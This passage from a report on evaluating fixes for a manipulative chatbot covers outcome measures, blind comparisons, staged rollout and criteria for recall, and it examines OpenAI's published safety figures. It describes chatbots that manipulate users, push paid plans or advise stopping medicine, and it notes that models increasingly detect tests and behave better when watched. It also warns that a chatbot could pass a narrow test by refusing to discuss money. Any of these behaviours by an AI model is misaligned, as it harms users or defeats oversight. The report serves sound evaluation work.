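To check whether the measures worked, Smith and colleagues recommend testing separately whether people recognise manipulation, adjust their trust, change their beliefs or behaviour less, resist, and leave, and whether the chatbot stops manipulating. For the invented company, five outcomes cover most of these tests.

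| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attempts | People judge both the model's drafts and the replies users received | The filter may hide a model that is getting worse |
| Recognition | Users say what they think the chatbot wanted | A user can recognise a tactic and still give in to it |
| Belief shift | Users rate a statement before and after the conversation, and again weeks later | Good information changes beliefs too |
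| Action | Records show purchases, refunds and completed cancellations | Some purchases suit the buyer |
| Leaving | Logs show who ends a conversation, changes model or closes an account | A user who leaves may also lose useful help |

A warning can help users recognize manipulation without reducing how often the model attempts it. A successful filter reduces the number of attempts that reach users, but it may leave their ability to recognize manipulation unchanged because they have less to notice. The company should therefore state in advance which outcome each measure is supposed to change, so that it can't later pick whichever number improved.

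Measuring whether users recognize manipulation is a particularly poor substitute for measuring how they act. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias made some people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A user of the invented chatbot who has just read that it promotes the paid plan might find it awkward to refuse.

Users' decisions to leave a conversation are hard to study because most experiments, like DISARM's, require participants to keep talking. The company can more easily test whether the chatbot stops manipulating after a user objects. It can add a message such as "Please stop pushing the paid plan" to replayed conversations and count the manipulative tactics in the next ten replies.

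### Judging old and new conversations blind

The most direct way to test a fix is to compare random samples of conversations from before and after it. Reviewers who know which conversations are newer may expect less manipulation in them, so the company should mix the two sets and remove dates, version names and any visible warnings. It should also include some conversations whose correct label it already knows, to measure how much manipulation the reviewers miss.

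Suppose reviewers found 10 manipulative conversations among 2,000 before the fix and 2 among 2,000 afterwards. The Wilson interval for the new sample runs from about 270 to 3,600 manipulative conversations a day. If the two rates were the same, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The samples are fair evidence that manipulation fell, but they don't show by how much.

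Distinguishing 700 remaining conversations a day from 280 is much harder. A sample of 2,000 would contain one or two cases at the higher rate and usually none or one at the lower. To have a good chance of telling the two rates apart, the company would need to read around 20,000 conversations, which would take 1,000 hours at three minutes each. It could save some of this time by sampling more heavily from conversations about prices and cancellation, then weighting the results.

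Comparing models on identical conversations takes less work, because it removes the differences between one day's users and another's. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent use, regenerated the last reply with the new model, and labelled the results automatically. The invented company could regenerate the last reply with both its old and new models and have people label both versions.

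Suppose it does this with 500 conversations. Both versions reply honestly in 480 and both manipulate in 10. Only the old version manipulates in 9, and only the new version does in 1. The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses to compare models, uses only the 10 conversations in which the versions differ. If neither version were worse, each of those 10 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

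Regenerating only the last reply with the new model doesn't test how it would have handled the earlier turns, which came from the old model. The new model may behave well at the end of a flattering conversation but be just as flattering when it writes every reply. Testing for that requires running whole conversations between the new model and a simulated user.

### Long conversations and staged release

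OpenAI moved to simulated conversations in its tests for emotional reliance, self-harm and other mental-health risks. A language model plays a difficult user and responds to what the tested model writes, so each test can develop differently. Graders score every reply. Scoring only the last one would miss a tactic that the model used earlier in the conversation.

Some risks appear only across several conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, mainly suicide and violence. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe replies to suicide and self-harm cases in tests spanning several conversations "improved by 39%". The page gives no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to about 28% or from 70% to about 97%. OpenAI also tested ordinary chats and found that users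 had no meaningful preference between replies with the notes and without them. The invented company needs a similar check, because a chatbot that stops manipulating by refusing to discuss money would pass a test that counts only manipulation.

Good test results may not carry over to real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a model could behave better when its input looks like a test. To check the new version in real use, the company can release it first to a random 1% of users, then to 10%, then to everyone, and stop if manipulation rises. It should assign each person, rather than each conversation, to one version so that it can follow people for several weeks.

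At the 1% stage, the invented chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day on the new version. If the manipulative share has fallen from 0.5% to 0.1%, about 10 of those will be manipulative instead of 50, and the difference should be clear within days. A small deterioration is much harder to see. Telling 0.13% from 0.10% would take about three weeks with a comparison group of equal size, even if the monitor made no mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that its live tests of rare bad replies have wide error bars. The company should keep measuring after the full release, when it has far more conversations to count.

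A month later, the company can ask a sample of users to rate the same statements again. By then, the changes in their beliefs might have faded or led to decisions. Users who have closed their accounts will be the hardest to reach, and some will have left because of the manipulation, so the company should report how many people didn't answer.

### A control group without protection

Measuring how much a warning reduces belief shift requires a comparison group that talks to the same chatbot without the warning. In the DISARM experiment, the 250 people in this group moved an average of 15 points toward a belief that the researchers themselves considered harmful. Nobody knows whether the researchers' explanation afterwards undid the change.

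There is still a serious argument for running such experiments. When researchers compared identity labels with no label, they found no detectable effect, although the labels had seemed a sensible protection. A company that gives everyone an untested warning may leave all its users exposed while believing it has protected them. If nobody knows whether a warning works, the people who don't get it aren't missing a proven benefit. Medical researchers justify placebo groups in a similar way.

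That defence applies better to volunteers than to customers. Volunteers can agree to talk to a chatbot that may mislead them, discuss something of little consequence, and get a full explanation within the hour. Researchers can exclude people in distress and repeat the belief rating after the explanation, then correct anyone who is still misled. Customers haven't agreed to any of this, and their money and health may be at stake.

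The argument also fails when the benefit is obvious. The company doesn't need an experiment to know that it should remove a false deadline. It can compare two protections on live users, or run the filter on stored conversations to see what it would have caught. If it can extend a new warning to only a tenth of its users each day, it can choose the order at random and compare users who have the warning with those still waiting. This is fair as long as the company doesn't slow the rollout to get better data. It shouldn't make anyone wait for protection from advice to stop taking medicine.

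### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI's account of its retrained GPT-5 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's claim of success. OpenAI reported that replies falling short of the desired behaviour had become 65–80% less common in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and emotional reliance. Clinicians estimated smaller reductions, of 39–52%, but they used a different comparison.

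OpenAI deserves credit for publishing how common these conversations were. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this meant 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third.

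OpenAI didn't publish how often the model replied badly before the changes. A 65% reduction could take the rate of bad replies from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people exposed. OpenAI also gave no margin of error for the reductions. The self-harm figure covers "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining.

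The automated tests showed larger gains, but they have another weakness. OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Tests chosen this way can make a new version look better than it is. Suppose two versions each fail a tenth of cases, and their failures are unrelated. If testers collect only the old version's failures, it scores 0% and the new one scores 90%, although neither is better overall. This effect can't explain all of OpenAI's improvement, since its measurements of live conversations also improved, but the test scores probably exaggerate the gain.

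A week after OpenAI's announcement, Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI hadn't described its measurement method in detail, explained why it chose these categories and left out others such as substance abuse, or promised regular updates. It also questioned the clinicians' independence and called for measurements over time instead of occasional snapshots based on metrics the company had selected itself. OpenAI had warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with the ones it had announced.

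Most of this criticism seems fair. The weaker point is Georgetown Law's suspicion that the clinicians had only evaluated finished models. OpenAI said that some of them had written ideal replies, which suggests they were involved earlier.

OpenAI did go on publishing test scores. The table shows the share of replies in its automated tests that didn't break its policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
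|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 99.5% | 93.8% |

The November model was slightly worse than the October one on both tests, though still far better than the August version. Early live measurements also suggested a decline in emotional reliance, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 especially improved on these tests. The slower "thinking" version did, with its emotional-reliance score rising from 78.5% to 95.5%, but the Instant version's score on the same test fell by 0.7 points in OpenAI's published table.

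By May 2026 OpenAI was reporting the simulated conversations described above, and the series became harder to follow. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm test, yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during live testing. OpenAI said in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that it would investigate the difference, and that scores from earlier reports were generally not comparable. The live test may have been too small to detect the problem, or the simulated users may have been unlike real ones.

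A little outside evidence comes from an MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI. It also found the new model significantly improved in simulated mental-health crises, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Overall, the evidence suggests that the October improvement was real and that most of it lasted through the next two releases. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT was better or worse in August 2026 than in October 2025.

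The invented company could avoid that uncertainty by freezing one set of test conversations and one written definition, and using both to test every later version, alongside any newer tests. It should keep the frozen set out of training, or the model may learn the answers. It should publish rates with their intervals as well as percentage reductions, and report any results that got worse. For example, the October GPT-5 gave slightly more wrong answers than the August version on a test of factual questions.

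### When a warning is not enough

A company has an incentive to warn users rather than withdraw its chatbot, because a warning lets it keep its customers. For some faults, a warning is also better for users. If the chatbot pushes a $20 plan, a user who reads the warning can check the price page, and the company can refund users who lose money. Withdrawing the chatbot would prevent that loss but take useful advice away from hundreds of thousands of people.

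The medicine cases are different. The invented chatbot encourages ten people a day to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A warning that halved its influence would still leave the equivalent of five people a day. If a router recognised 90% of these conversations and sent them to another model, one person a day would still get the dangerous advice. Banning the topic wouldn't help that person, because the ban depends on recognising the same conversations. The company has to stop using that version of the model altogether, even if it keeps the chatbot running on another.

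Georgetown Law recommends that companies recall a chatbot entirely if they can't stem dangerous sycophancy, following recall procedures from other industries. It also suggests asking companies which number or severity of incidents triggers a recall, and how long they take to start one. The invented company should write down its answers before an incident. It could commit to withdrawing the model, or the affected function, if any of these is true:

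- The manipulation could lead to a death or another loss that nobody can repair, and rerouting misses some of the conversations.
- The people most affected can't make use of a warning, for example because they are children or in acute distress.
- The upper end of the estimate is still above 1,000 manipulative conversations a day after 30 days.
- The company can't measure the manipulation well enough to know whether it is falling.

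The limit in the third condition is invented, and a company that handles riskier subjects should choose a lower one. Setting the limit early matters more than its exact value, because a team that has spent a month on a fix will be tempted to allow itself another month.

Withdrawing a model also has drawbacks, as the protests over GPT-4o showed, and attached users may move to copies with fewer safeguards. These are reasons to give notice and offer a replacement when the danger is low enough to allow it, but not to keep the model in service indefinitely with a warning.

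### Lifting the measures

Temporary measures need an end because they also do harm. At the start, the filter stopped 3,600 manipulative conversations a day and wrongly altered about 500 harmless ones, a ratio of roughly seven to one. After curtailing, it stops as few as 300 a day and still wrongly alters about 500, so it may be doing more harm than good, except in conversations where the stakes are high.

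| Measure | When the company can lift it | What it should check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A corrected version does better than both the faulty version and the old one in blind comparisons | Manipulation at each stage of the release |
| Rerouting | The original model matches the replacement on the risky subjects, including in long conversations | A larger sample from those subjects |
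| Ban on discussing plans | Replays mention the free plan and true prices as often as a neutral prompt does | Purchases followed by refunds |
| Output filter | The model's unfiltered drafts have stayed below the limit for several weeks | Drafts and complaints |
| Intent disclosure | The aim no longer exists in the prompt or the training rewards | Any later change to either |
| Tactic tags | The tactic has become so rare that most tags are wrong | Whether users trust untagged replies too much |
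| Monitor | Never completely, though the company can reduce it to a sample | Recall on new tactics |

The company should remove one measure at a time and wait for enough data before removing the next. If it removes the filter and the warning in the same week and complaints rise, it won't know which one users needed.

The amount of data needed depends on the limit. If reviewers find no cases, the upper end of the Wilson interval is about 3.84 divided by the number of conversations they read. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations are manipulative therefore takes about 38,000 clean ones. For the medicine cases, which make up 1 in 100,000 conversations, it would take ten times as many to show any fall in the rate. The company can reduce this number by reviewing only conversations about medicines. If there are 10,000 of these a day, the ten dangerous ones make up 0.1%, and about 3,800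 clean conversations would show an improvement. The company should also replay the original dangerous conversations many times.

Even a long run of clean results covers only the situations the company has examined. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A new operator, a price rise or a model update could bring the manipulation back in a different form. Skumanich and Kim propose keeping a record of what staff observed, how they interpreted it and what they did. With this record, the invented company could restore a measure within hours, using the settings and limits it has already tested.
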